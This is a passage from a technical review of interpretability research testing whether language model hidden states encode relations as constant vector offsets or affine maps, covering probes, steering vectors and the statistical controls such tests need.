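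The method searches the full vocabulary and excludes no words, so a short candidate list can't explain its success. The score depends only on which token ranks first, so W s + b could be far from o and still count as a success, much as 3CosAdd can succeed without a parallelogram. The capital-city map must distinguish France from Germany to be right so often, but Hernandez and colleagues didn't test whether each map works only for its own relation. They also acknowledge that they tested only a small selection of relations.

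### Adding a vector inside the model

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for constant offsets in the updates a language model makes to its hidden state. After every layer, they passed the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the decoder head, which the model normally uses only after the last layer. When 24-layer GPT2-Medium had to name the capital of Poland, the top token was *Poland* in layers 15 to 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 on. The change came from the feed-forward output that layer 19 added to the hidden state.

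Merullo and colleagues asked whether this output was specific to Poland. They saved the output vector and used it to replace the feed-forward outputs of the last few layers while the model processed an unrelated text. The text repeated random words and a country, as in "table mug free China table mug free", so that the model would predict *China* next. If the vector represented the general step from a country to its capital, the prediction should change to *Beijing*. They ran the same test with vectors for capitalizing a word and for putting a verb in the past tense, each taken from a single prompt.

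| Task | Correct answer becomes the top token (%) | No real effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 21.3 | about 37 |
| Capitalized form | 53.5 | about 4 |
| Past tense | 7.8 | about 19 |

Even when the correct capital didn't come first, it rose from about tenth place to third on average. The most common failure was that the country itself stayed in first place. Merullo and colleagues allowed every token as an answer, including the one in the prompt, so the result resembles the unrestricted test with word vectors.

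This experiment tests the first claim for a step within the model's computation rather than for the vectors of two separate words. It gives the claim some support, because the same vector changed the predictions for many countries in the expected direction. But the vector for capitals may partly mean "some capital city", with the specific city depending on what the state already contains. The model sometimes produced a wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia, which suggests this. The main comparison, with the unmodified model, doesn't distinguish the relation from a general shift towards predicting cities, so the premise about correctly matched pairs remains unchecked.

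For capitalization, Merullo and colleagues also measured a baseline by removing the feed-forward parts of the top third of the network. This reduced accuracy on a task about the colours of objects from 41% to 4.5%. Putting the saved vector in place of those parts raised it to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector reduced accuracy to zero, as one would expect if the opposite direction produced lower-case letters.

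The results don't generalize well. In GPT-J, capitalization worked about as well as in GPT2-Medium, but the effects on capital cities and past tenses were weak. Merullo and colleagues also tested GPT2-Medium on relations that aren't one-to-one, such as countries and their languages, and found no sign of the two-stage pattern in which the country appears first and then the answer. The results for plural nouns, which are one-to-one, were mostly negative too.

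Hernandez and colleagues' affine map had a faithfulness of 0.88 on countries and languages. The models differ, but one would expect this contrast from the formulas, because many countries share a language. A matrix can discard the differences between those countries, while a constant offset has to preserve them.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another case of adding a vector. GPT-J normally continues "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit" by recommending Florence. With a country-capital vector added to its activations, it recommends Rome. The vector evokes the relation, but it needn't equal *Rome* minus *Italy*. It may only trigger a lookup of the capital, with the remaining layers finding the right one in some other way.

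### The BATS relations

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) applied the affine method to BATS. For each relation, they wrote a prompt, derived W and b from eight examples, and tested the map on the remaining pairs that the model answered correctly. They also tested the parts of the map separately, using W s and s + b.

| Relations and model | W s alone (%) | Full affine map (%) |
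|---|---|---|
| Morphology, GPT-J | 90 | 95 |
| All other relations, GPT-J | 40 | 61 |
| Plurals in four languages, Llama-7b | 56 | 68 |
| Colours of things, Llama-7b | 19 | 70 |

Reproducing morphological relations depends almost entirely on the matrix, and neither s + b nor the Translation baseline could do it. For the colours of things, s + b alone reached 45%, so the added vector contributes more there. Xia and Kalita conclude that models use multiplication for some relations and addition for others.

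This result doesn't conflict with those for word2vec, where inflection had the most regular offsets, because s + b goes from a middle layer to the last one, as Translation does. Xia and Kalita show that adding a vector can't complete the model's computation for word forms. They didn't measure whether *followed* minus *follow* is similar to *jumped* minus *jump* within a layer. The success of s + b on colours isn't clear evidence of an offset, because several things in BATS have the same colour, and a vector that favours common colours would get some of them right.

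The 90% figure is an average over 14 relations, although BATS has 20 for inflection and derivation, and Xia and Kalita describe relations with prefixes as an exception to the pattern. For each relation, they took the best result from layers 3 to 9, which makes the average higher than it would be for a layer chosen in advance. The cross-language average for plurals covers German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, half of the eight languages they tested.

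The scoring method causes a more serious problem. Only the first token counts, and word forms often begin with the same letters as the word they come from. If a model writes *sadness* as *sad* followed by *ness*, a map that merely repeats *sad* gets full credit. Xia and Kalita checked how often this might matter by counting what the matrix produced for three relations:

| Relation | Complete form | Only a stem | Wrong |
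|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verbs to nouns in *-tion* | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjectives to nouns in *-ness* | 7 | 35 | 6 |

The results for plurals are convincing. The matrix even turned *child* into *children* and *woman* into *women*, which a rule about adding *s* couldn't do. For words in *-ness*, however, most of the outputs don't show that the map added the suffix. None of Xia and Kalita's comparison methods repeats the subject, so it is unclear how much of the 90% depends on shared stems. The premise about nearness therefore remains unchecked in a new form. With word vectors, the worry was that b* might be the nearest neighbour of b, whereas here b and b* can share their first token.

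Xia and Kalita also didn't test causality. They relied on Hernandez and colleagues' finding, from a different set of relations, that the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

### Applying one relation's map to another

A map may give the right answers without representing the relation it comes from. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The tests used Hernandez and colleagues' 47 relations and then an extended set of 79, in which many relations overlapped by design.

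Many maps were interchangeable. The extended set contains three relations about gender, whose subjects are occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics. Each of the three maps scored about 0.65 on each of the three relations, and the map for occupations did better on characteristics than the map for characteristics did. Relations whose answers were countries formed a similar group, as did relations whose answers were opposites. GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B all showed the same kind of grouping.

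Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract general properties, such as "the country of X", rather than encode particular relations. A defender of the second claim could reply that it is fine for one map to serve several relations. The gender associated with an occupation and the gender associated with a degree may be the same relation with different subjects. In the original set, where the relations had less in common, most maps worked best on their own relation. The experiment counts against labelling a map "city in country" when it works just as well for other things that have a country, but it doesn't rule out affine maps.

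It also supports the suspicion that shared first tokens may partly explain the high scores on superlatives in the earlier experiments. The map for a word's first letter worked well on superlatives, even though the first letter has nothing to do with their meaning. Christ and colleagues think this is probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

The maps were trained on the correct answers rather than derived from the model's computation, so a map followed by the decoder head is very close to a probe. It can show that a property is available in the hidden state, but not that the model itself uses an affine map.

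Christ and colleagues compressed collections of maps into much smaller systems of shared parameters. The 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers, while systems with fewer than one million achieved higher scores on the relations they had learned. On new subjects from the extended set, the average score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer. The maps scored above this baseline on 49 relations, equal to it on eight and below it on 22. The 0.42 isn't directly comparable to Hernandez and colleagues' 0.59, because although both scores are called faithfulness, Christ and colleagues measured agreement with the correct answer and not with the model's prediction.

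### Parallelograms in Llama-2

Feucht and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7b is the closest counterpart to the old analogy test. They put the same introductory phrase before each word, took the word's hidden state at the same layer, and calculated b + a* − a. Both offsets lie in one space, so the experiment tests the first claim directly.

With the unmodified hidden states, the nearest word was correct in 47% of cases. Feucht and colleagues suspected that irrelevant information was interfering. An analogy about meaning needs only some of the information in a hidden state. The hidden state of *boat*, for example, has to represent the word's spelling, first letter and singular form as well as its meaning.

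To isolate the relevant part, they used the model's attention heads, the units that copy information from one token to another. Earlier work had identified some heads that copy the meaning of a word and others that copy its exact tokens. Each head has two matrices, V and O, whose product determines what it copies. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest meaning heads:

L = the sum of O V over the 80 heads

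Multiplying every hidden state by L before repeating the test raised accuracy to 80%. The answer was now the word whose transformed state was nearest to L b + L a* − L a. For capital cities, this arithmetic was as accurate as asking the model the question after five examples. A second matrix, built from the attention heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes in spelling such as *code* to *coding*.

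These scores are better evidence of parallel offsets than scores on the standard word-vector test, because Feucht and colleagues didn't exclude the question's own words. As the section on exclusion showed, b* can then score higher than b only if the two offsets are within about 60 degrees of each other, assuming they are equally long. An accuracy of 80% implies that most of the offsets meet this condition after the transformation. The researchers also didn't fit the matrix L to the answers, because it comes from heads identified through copying and not from the analogy questions.

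The candidates, however, were only the words in the same category. The Google set has 37 pairs of singular and plural nouns, which gives 74 candidates, whereas a normal vocabulary has many thousands. A word that isn't on the list, such as *colour*, can't be chosen over *colors*. Part of the 80% therefore depends on the restricted choice, and the figure isn't comparable to an open-vocabulary score. Feucht and colleagues show the level of random guessing, which accounts for the length of the list but not for which words are missing from it.

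They also compared L with the sum over all attention heads. The sum did worse in most categories, but selecting particular heads brought no advantage for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. They didn't include the nearest neighbour of b without an offset as a baseline, or compare correct pairs with shuffled ones. A general direction from countries to cities could therefore explain some of the success on capitals, as it did with word2vec.

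Present participles were harder than capitals, although they seem simpler, and the wrong answer was often one of the words in the question. Feucht and colleagues expected their method to fail on opposites, because the same offset would have to lead from *possible* to *impossible* and back again. This is a good reason to expect failure on antonyms in general, but the Google category always goes from a plain word to its negative form. *Likely : unlikely* and *possible : impossible* could therefore have the same offset, so the poor result in that category still needs an explanation.

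*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) compares true combinations of words with scrambled ones in Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. But it measures the orientation of groups of three to six tokens, so it doesn't test any of the three claims.

### Reading facts from a subject's hidden state

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give a theoretical reason to expect the third claim to be true. Suppose a model has to remember R facts about each person. It can build the person's vector from R blocks, one for the birthplace, another for the occupation, and so on. A small feed-forward network then only has to select the block for the requested fact. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store the facts about N subjects this way with vectors of length 6R log N + 1, which grows very slowly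 as N increases.

In this design, affine readouts are exact for relations that have no constant offset. For example, a matrix that keeps the birthplace block and discards the others reads out every birthplace, but the offset from a person to a birthplace varies because it also has to remove that person's occupation and other facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on 4,096 subjects with randomly assigned facts, and the learned vectors had the predicted structure. Linear readouts were nearly perfect whenever the vectors were long enough. As a control, they trained models whose subject vectors stayed at their random starting values. Those models could also learn the facts if their vectors were long enough, but linear readouts from the subject vectors were no better than chance. The accuracy of the readouts therefore depended on structure the vectors acquired in training and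 not just on the power of the method.

In a causal test of the small models, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, invented new facts, and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded these facts in the same format. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so its feed-forward part had learned to select a fact rather than just memorizing the old ones.

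The evidence is weaker for real language models. Ravfogel and colleagues tested five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B, on the names of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They trained an affine map from the hidden state at the end of a name to the decoder head's vector for the first token of the answer. They then tested the map on names held out from training, with every token in the vocabulary as a candidate.

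On T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the map found the right token in 53% to 55% of cases in three models. Always giving the most common answer would have been right in 14% to 18% of cases. As in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, the test included only facts that the model knew. The map worked best about three quarters of the way through the network.

This experiment uses the same formula as an affine map but tests the third claim. Because the map is learned from training examples, its success shows that the information is present in a linear form, but not that the model retrieves it through that map. Hernandez and colleagues avoided training because a classifier can learn to solve a task by itself. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

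The results by layer show how much a probe can achieve without stored facts about the person. For people, the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit when the right answer isn't first, was 0.69 in the best layer but already 0.44 before the first layer. At that point, the model hasn't yet combined the tokens of the name, so the vector for the last token of *Miles Davis* is the same as for anyone else whose name ends in that token. Much of the 0.44 must come from common answers and from clues in surnames, which can suggest a nationality or a native language. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 is better evidence of knowledge about individual people than 0.69 alone. Comparing the score with the most common answer doesn't remove the clues in surnames, so it only partly tests the premise that the structure belongs to correctly matched pairs.

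### Offsets between whole sentences

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive both constant offsets and linear probes from one assumption. They treat a sentence's hidden state as a sum of parts, each of which combines a word with its role. For "the actor will see the chef", this gives

h = part(actor, subject) + part(see, verb) + part(chef, object) + constant

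Replacing *actor* with *linguist* changes h by part(linguist, subject) − part(actor, subject). The other parts cancel, so the change doesn't depend on the verb or the object. A probe for the subject is a matrix that recovers the subject's part of h and discards the rest.

Zhang and McCoy tested this with sentences built from 77 occupations and five verbs, in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and three models built to produce sentence vectors. In the language models, they used the hidden state of the full stop, which earlier work had found to summarize the sentence. For each question, they combined the vectors of three sentences to predict the vector of a fourth. They kept all the sentences as candidates, including the three in the question, to avoid the problem caused by excluding the question's words in word analogy tests.

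In ModernBERT, one of the sentence-vector models, offsets for the same replacement had an average cosine of 0.89, or an angle of about 27 degrees. This is far closer to parallel than the 73 degrees for word2vec's inflection offsets. The sum of parts accounted for over 90% of the variation in the sentence-vector models and over 60% in the language models. Offsets calculated from the fitted parts worked at least as well in the analogy test as offsets between actual hidden states.

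Nearness alone could not have produced good results, because each sentence has about 150 neighbours that differ from it by one word, and the program has to find the right one. A vague direction such as "some other occupation" would not be enough either, because the candidates include sentences with the wrong replacement. Of all the experiments on the first claim, this one best meets the premises about candidates, nearness and matched pairs.

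The experiment doesn't establish whether its results apply to the relations in word analogy tests. Changing *actor* to *linguist* in two sentences involves the same two words each time, while going from *France* to *Paris* and from *Germany* to *Berlin* involves four different words. A sentence vector can be an exact sum of its parts even if the vectors for countries and capitals form no parallelograms. The offsets don't confirm Zhang and McCoy's full theory either, because they would be constant in any model where each role contributes separately to the sum. The theory also requires a word to have the same underlying vector in different roles, such as *chef* as subject and as object, and an analogy that changes only the subject doesn't test that.

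## Controls that a test on activations needs

All five premises behind the word analogy tests can also fail in a transformer, though the failures often look different. A mean offset or a trained map can also overfit the pairs used to produce it. The table lists a control for each of these six problems.

| Assumption behind a high score | How it can fail in a transformer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The relations are representative | Relations with few possible answers raise the average | Compare with the commonest answer, and report each relation and the macro-average |
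| The score rewards parallel offsets | A component that all hidden states share raises every cosine | Subtract the mean, and measure the angles between offsets directly |
| The arithmetic finds the answer | The list of candidates leaves out the subject or the prompt's words | Allow them all and count how often each comes back |
| The offset adds something to nearness | The subject's own vector is still part of the edited state | Run the same search from the unchanged state |
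| Only correct pairs have parallel offsets | The direction means "some capital city" | Shuffle the pairs, and try offsets from other relations |
| The result holds for new pairs | The method has already used the test pairs | Hold out pairs |

### The subject's own vector

Each layer of a transformer only adds to the hidden state (a residual connection), so the subject's vector carries forward from layer to layer. If an experimenter adds a country-to-capital offset to the state for *France*, the sum still contains the full vector for *France*, and *France* may remain the nearest word. 3CosAdd fails in the same way when it returns b, and this was the most common failure when Merullo and colleagues added a saved vector inside GPT2-Medium.

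The search should allow every word as an answer, including the subject, the words of the example pairs and the words of the prompt. Counting the wrong answers by type also helps. If the search returns *France* for France, the offset is too short or points the wrong way. If it returns *Berlin*, the offset leads to the right class of words but the wrong member.

Ravfogel and colleagues made some of their transformers too small to store all the facts and classified those models' errors. In 78% to 84% of the errors, the model gave a different fact about the right subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The models had evidently retrieved the subject's facts but output the wrong one.

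Running the same search without the offset shows how many answers depend on the offset. This control is the counterpart of Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline. If the experiment reads out answers with the decoder head, the unchanged state should go through the decoder head too.

Copying part of the subject can also produce correct answers. Christ and colleagues found a group of relations whose maps worked for one another although their meanings had little in common. The group included the company that makes a computer chip and the mathematician a theorem is named after. These maps behaved much like an identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Names of chips and theorems often contain the answer, as *Fermat's last theorem* does. Pairs whose answer shares a token with the subject therefore need a separate score.

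### A component that all hidden states share

Unlike two unrelated word2vec vectors, two unrelated hidden states often have a high cosine. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes a hidden state h with a simple model:

h = μ + e

Here μ is the same for every state in a layer, and e is specific to the word and its context. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and at right angles to μ, the cosine between two states is about

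|μ|² / (|μ|² + |e|²)

A mean cosine of 0.6 would then imply that the common component makes up 60% of a state's squared length.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports a mean cosine of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and nearly 1 in its last layer. Newer models vary widely. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares states at the end of different prompts and reports about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 for a Pythia model. Researchers therefore have to measure the common component in the model, layer and position they are testing.

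The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the mean state from every state. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered the hidden states in layer 6 of Pythia-160m. The mean cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 afterwards. They compare the uncentred states to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre their data before computing any of their measures, for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B.

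However, a mean cosine near zero after centring is not a finding about the model. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths once their mean is subtracted, their mean cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For 100 words, that is about −0.01. The informative figure in Brzozowski and Chung's result is therefore 0.362.

For offsets, the common component often makes no difference, because it cancels:

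(μ + a*) − (μ + a) = a* − a

Centring therefore leaves the angles between offsets unchanged, as long as all the states come from the same layer and position and the experimenter doesn't normalize them first. But the predicted state b + a* − a still contains μ once. If μ has length 3 and the part specific to each state has length 1, two unrelated states have a cosine of 0.9. A predicted state with a cosine of 0.9 to the state for *Paris* would then be no closer to it than an unrelated state.

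The common component doesn't cancel when the two states come from different layers, as they do in the Translation baseline, which adds a mean offset to a middle-layer state to predict one in the last layer. If s and o are now the specific parts of the subject's and the object's states, the offset is

(μ_late + o) − (μ_early + s) = (μ_late − μ_early) + (o − s)

When the subject and object vectors come from different layers, every offset contains the same difference between those layers, whatever the relation. The offsets can therefore look parallel even when the subjects and objects are unrelated. Subtracting each layer's mean from its vectors removes this shared difference.

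The mean used for centring should come from a broad sample of words, not from the test pairs. Centring the countries on the average country and the capitals on the average capital would make the mean offset between them zero, which would remove the direction being tested.

A few coordinates can also dominate the cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three coordinates often dominated them in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these were not the coordinates that mattered most for the models' behaviour. They recommend standardizing, which centres the activations and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung object that the coordinate axes of a hidden state are arbitrary, so there is no good reason to rescale along them. Standardizing also changes the angles between offsets, which centring does not. A result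 that appears only after standardizing needs some justification for this step.

Even when the average cosine is zero, the usual formula for random directions can understate how much cosines vary. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the hidden state. For mismatched tokens, the cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 0.016. The measured cosines vary about twice as much because the vectors lie mostly within 500 to 800 dimensions. Mismatched examples from the same model therefore give a more accurate estimate of chance than the formula does.

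### Always giving the same answer

Suppose 30 of the 50 subjects in a test share one answer and the other 20 are divided among four other answers. A map that always gives the most common answer scores 60%. If accuracy is calculated separately for each answer and then averaged, the map scores only 20%, because its accuracy is 100% on one answer and 0% on the other four.

When Christ and colleagues tested their trained maps on new subjects from the original 47 relations, the maps did worse on 13 relations than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and at least as well on the other 34. This baseline matters a great deal for languages, colours and genders, but hardly matters for capitals, because each country has a different one.

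A high average can hide such relations, which is one reason to report each relation separately. The macro-average, which weights every relation equally, is also safer here than accuracy over all questions. Many experiments keep only the facts the model knows, so in accuracy over all questions, a relation with 200 known facts counts ten times as much as one with 20.

### Pairs that the method has already used

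The mean of 50 unrelated offsets has an average cosine of about 0.14 with those same offsets, as an earlier section explained. An affine map, which is a matrix plus an added vector, can fit its training pairs much more closely. If each state has 4,096 numbers, the map can almost always reproduce 40 training pairs exactly, even if the pairings are shuffled. Only accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore evidence of a relation, and both Ravfogel and colleagues and Xia and Kalita measured it.

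*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed another control for probes. In the main task, a probe identifies a word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, an early language model whose vectors depend on context. The control task randomly assigns each word one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

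| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate, but it is far better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% versus 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0).

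*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticizes Hewitt and Liang's control task. In real text, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best strategy is then to memorize the labels and guess the most frequent one for new words, which has little to do with language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74.48% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper explains that the representation itself may help a probe learn random labels, so high accuracy on the control task isn't always due to the probe.

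For relations such as "capital of", holding out subjects makes the control task mostly unnecessary. No probe can predict the random label of a country that wasn't in its training data, so every probe would do no better than chance on the control. It is more useful to train the same map on shuffled country-capital pairs and test it on held-out countries. Any remaining success comes from the general difference between countries and capitals.

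### Adding vectors to a running model

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A long enough vector will change the output whatever its direction, so the simplest control is a random vector of the same length. But a steering vector can easily outperform a random one, since the random one has no connection to the task.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) argues for a stricter control than a random vector. A vector intended to make a model reason according to one ethical framework may only make it discuss ethics more. A random vector has no such general effect, so outperforming one is weak evidence that the vector is specific to its framework. The paper instead uses a vector for a rival framework as the control, built from the same data in the same way, and reports that the vectors are interchangeable. For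 capitals, a similar control would be the offset from countries to their largest city that isn't the capital. If adding that offset to *France* also produced *Paris*, the vector for capitals might only represent "a major city".

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared several vectors of equal length. They gave each model a prompt with wrongly paired examples, such as *dog* with the Spanish for *cat*, and added a vector meant to restore the correct task. They scored each vector's effect relative to a strong intervention that copied the final token's states from a correct prompt at every remaining layer.

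| Vector added | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Three other vectors taken from the model | at most 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Random vector | at most 0.09 | 0.18 |

In Qwen, a vector from a different task worked at least as well as the task's own vector. A researcher who used only the random vector as a control would have missed this and concluded that the effect was specific, because the task's vector clearly beat the random one. The other two comparison vectors are weaker evidence against specificity, because they came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the contrast may not hold for Llama and Qwen in general.

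*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found more specific effects. At 109 settings, vectors built from contrasting examples moved the model's behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. Three kinds of control vector had almost no effect: random vectors of equal length, vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the contrast vectors did. The paper draws only 20 vectors for each comparison at each setting and treats the resulting percentiles as descriptive. This is sensible because the largest of 20 values lies near the 95th percentile on average, so 20 draws can't locate the 97.5th.

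Shuffling countries and capitals doesn't work as a control for a mean offset. The average of all the offsets is

mean offset = average capital − average country

and this is the same however the pairs are matched. The mean offset therefore contains nothing about which capital belongs to which country. If adding it to *France* gives *Paris* and not *Berlin*, the information that separates the two must come from the state for *France* or from the model's later layers.

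It also helps to measure the vector's length relative to natural differences between states, and to check whether the edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. In Shih and colleagues' experiment, the vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between a correct and a shuffled prompt, and they had almost no effect when shortened to that natural length. When Ravfogel and colleagues changed one fact about a subject in their small models, they also checked that the answers about its other relations stayed the same.

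### Fifty countries and their capitals

The following design combines these controls in a test of whether "capital of" is a constant offset at one layer.

1. Choose 50 countries whose capitals the model knows. Leave out cases like Singapore and Mexico, where the two names overlap. Put the same phrase before all 100 names, such as Feucht and colleagues' "She travelled to", and take the hidden state at the last token of each name.

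2. Choose the layer with the help of other relations. Picking the layer where these 50 pairs do best would inflate the result.

3. Centre the states, using the mean over a few thousand other words after the same phrase.

4. Calculate the OCS from the 1,225 cosines between the 50 offsets.

5. Shuffle the capitals 50 times, and calculate the OCS of each shuffled set and the PCS.

6. Divide the countries into five groups of ten. For each group, calculate the mean offset from the other 40 pairs, add it to each of the ten countries and find the nearest word. The candidates should include thousands of ordinary words, all 100 names and the words of the phrase.

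7. Search again without the offset, once among all the candidates and once among the 50 capitals only.

The 1,225 cosines are not independent, because each offset contributes to 49 of them. A margin of error should therefore come from resampling the countries rather than the cosines. The shuffles provide a simpler check. If pairing made no difference, the correct pairs would have a higher OCS than all 50 shuffled sets only about 2% of the time (1 in 51).

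Shuffling the pairs leaves the mean offset unchanged, so a higher OCS for the correct pairs mainly reflects shorter offsets, meaning that *France* is closer to *Paris* than to the average capital. The search among the 50 capitals tests this more directly.

### Three patterns of results

The numbers in this table are hypothetical. The last five rows count countries out of 50.

| Hypothetical result | Regular offset | Two classes only | Weak offset |
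|---|---|---|---|
| OCS, correct pairs | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| OCS, shuffled pairs | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| PCS | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Cosine of held-out offsets with the mean offset | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| With the offset: correct capital | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| With the offset: another capital | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| With the offset: the country itself | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| With the offset: some other word | 1 | 3 | 1 |
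| Without the offset: nearest capital is correct | 47 | 2 | 45 |

The "regular offset" results would be good evidence for a constant direction. The correct pairs are clearly more parallel than the shuffled ones, and adding the offset usually gives the right capital even though the country itself is a permitted answer. In the last row, the nearest of the 50 capitals is already the correct one for 47 countries without the offset, so the offset mainly moves the state from countries to capitals, while the country's own vector determines which capital. To claim that the direction means "capital" and not "major city", the researcher would still have to test the offset from countries to other cities.

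In the "two classes only" column, the held-out cosine is 0.70, but shuffled pairs would score about 0.69, and the search returns the wrong capital far more often than the right one. The model separates countries from capitals at this layer, but the test gives no evidence that it links each country to its own capital there.

In the "weak offset" results, the correct pairs are twice as parallel as the shuffled ones, and the nearest capital is usually the right one. Measuring only accuracy would miss this, because the search returns the country itself 48 times out of 50. For vectors of equal length, the search can return *Paris* instead of *France* only if the mean offset covers more than half the distance between them. With an OCS of 0.20, it covers about a fifth. Adding three times the mean offset would, on average, rank *Paris* above *France*, though some other word might rank higher still.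 Researchers should choose any such multiplier on the training pairs.

### When a strict test rejects real structure

Fournier and colleagues stress that a strict nearest-word test on word vectors can reject a regularity that exists. This is more likely with hidden states because they also contain unrelated information. Feucht and colleagues' vector arithmetic became much more accurate after they applied a transformation that emphasizes word meaning, and it worked just as well when they kept only the transformation's 256 strongest directions out of 4,096. A test on the full states would have missed much of this structure. Searching for a suitable subspace is legitimate if the search doesn't use the test answers, and theirs didn't.

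An intervention can also be too strict a test, because a natural-sized edit at a single point can fail even if the model uses the information it contains. Shih and colleagues took the state from each model's successful run on a correct prompt and copied it into the shuffled prompt, at the final token and one layer only. The effect was 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama, on a scale where copying the states at all the remaining layers gives 1. It may have been this small because the task's information was spread over several tokens and layers.

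A relation can also be linear without being an offset. Xia and Kalita's matrices reproduced word forms that no added vector could, and a rotation can map each month to the next. A low OCS is therefore a reason to try an affine map, test it on the same held-out countries, and compare it with a map trained on shuffled pairs. Forty training pairs are very few for a matrix with 16 million entries, so the map will need a restriction, such as Ravfogel and colleagues' limit of 512 independent directions, or information from the model's derivatives. Without either, failure on the held-out countries may only mean that there were too few training examples.
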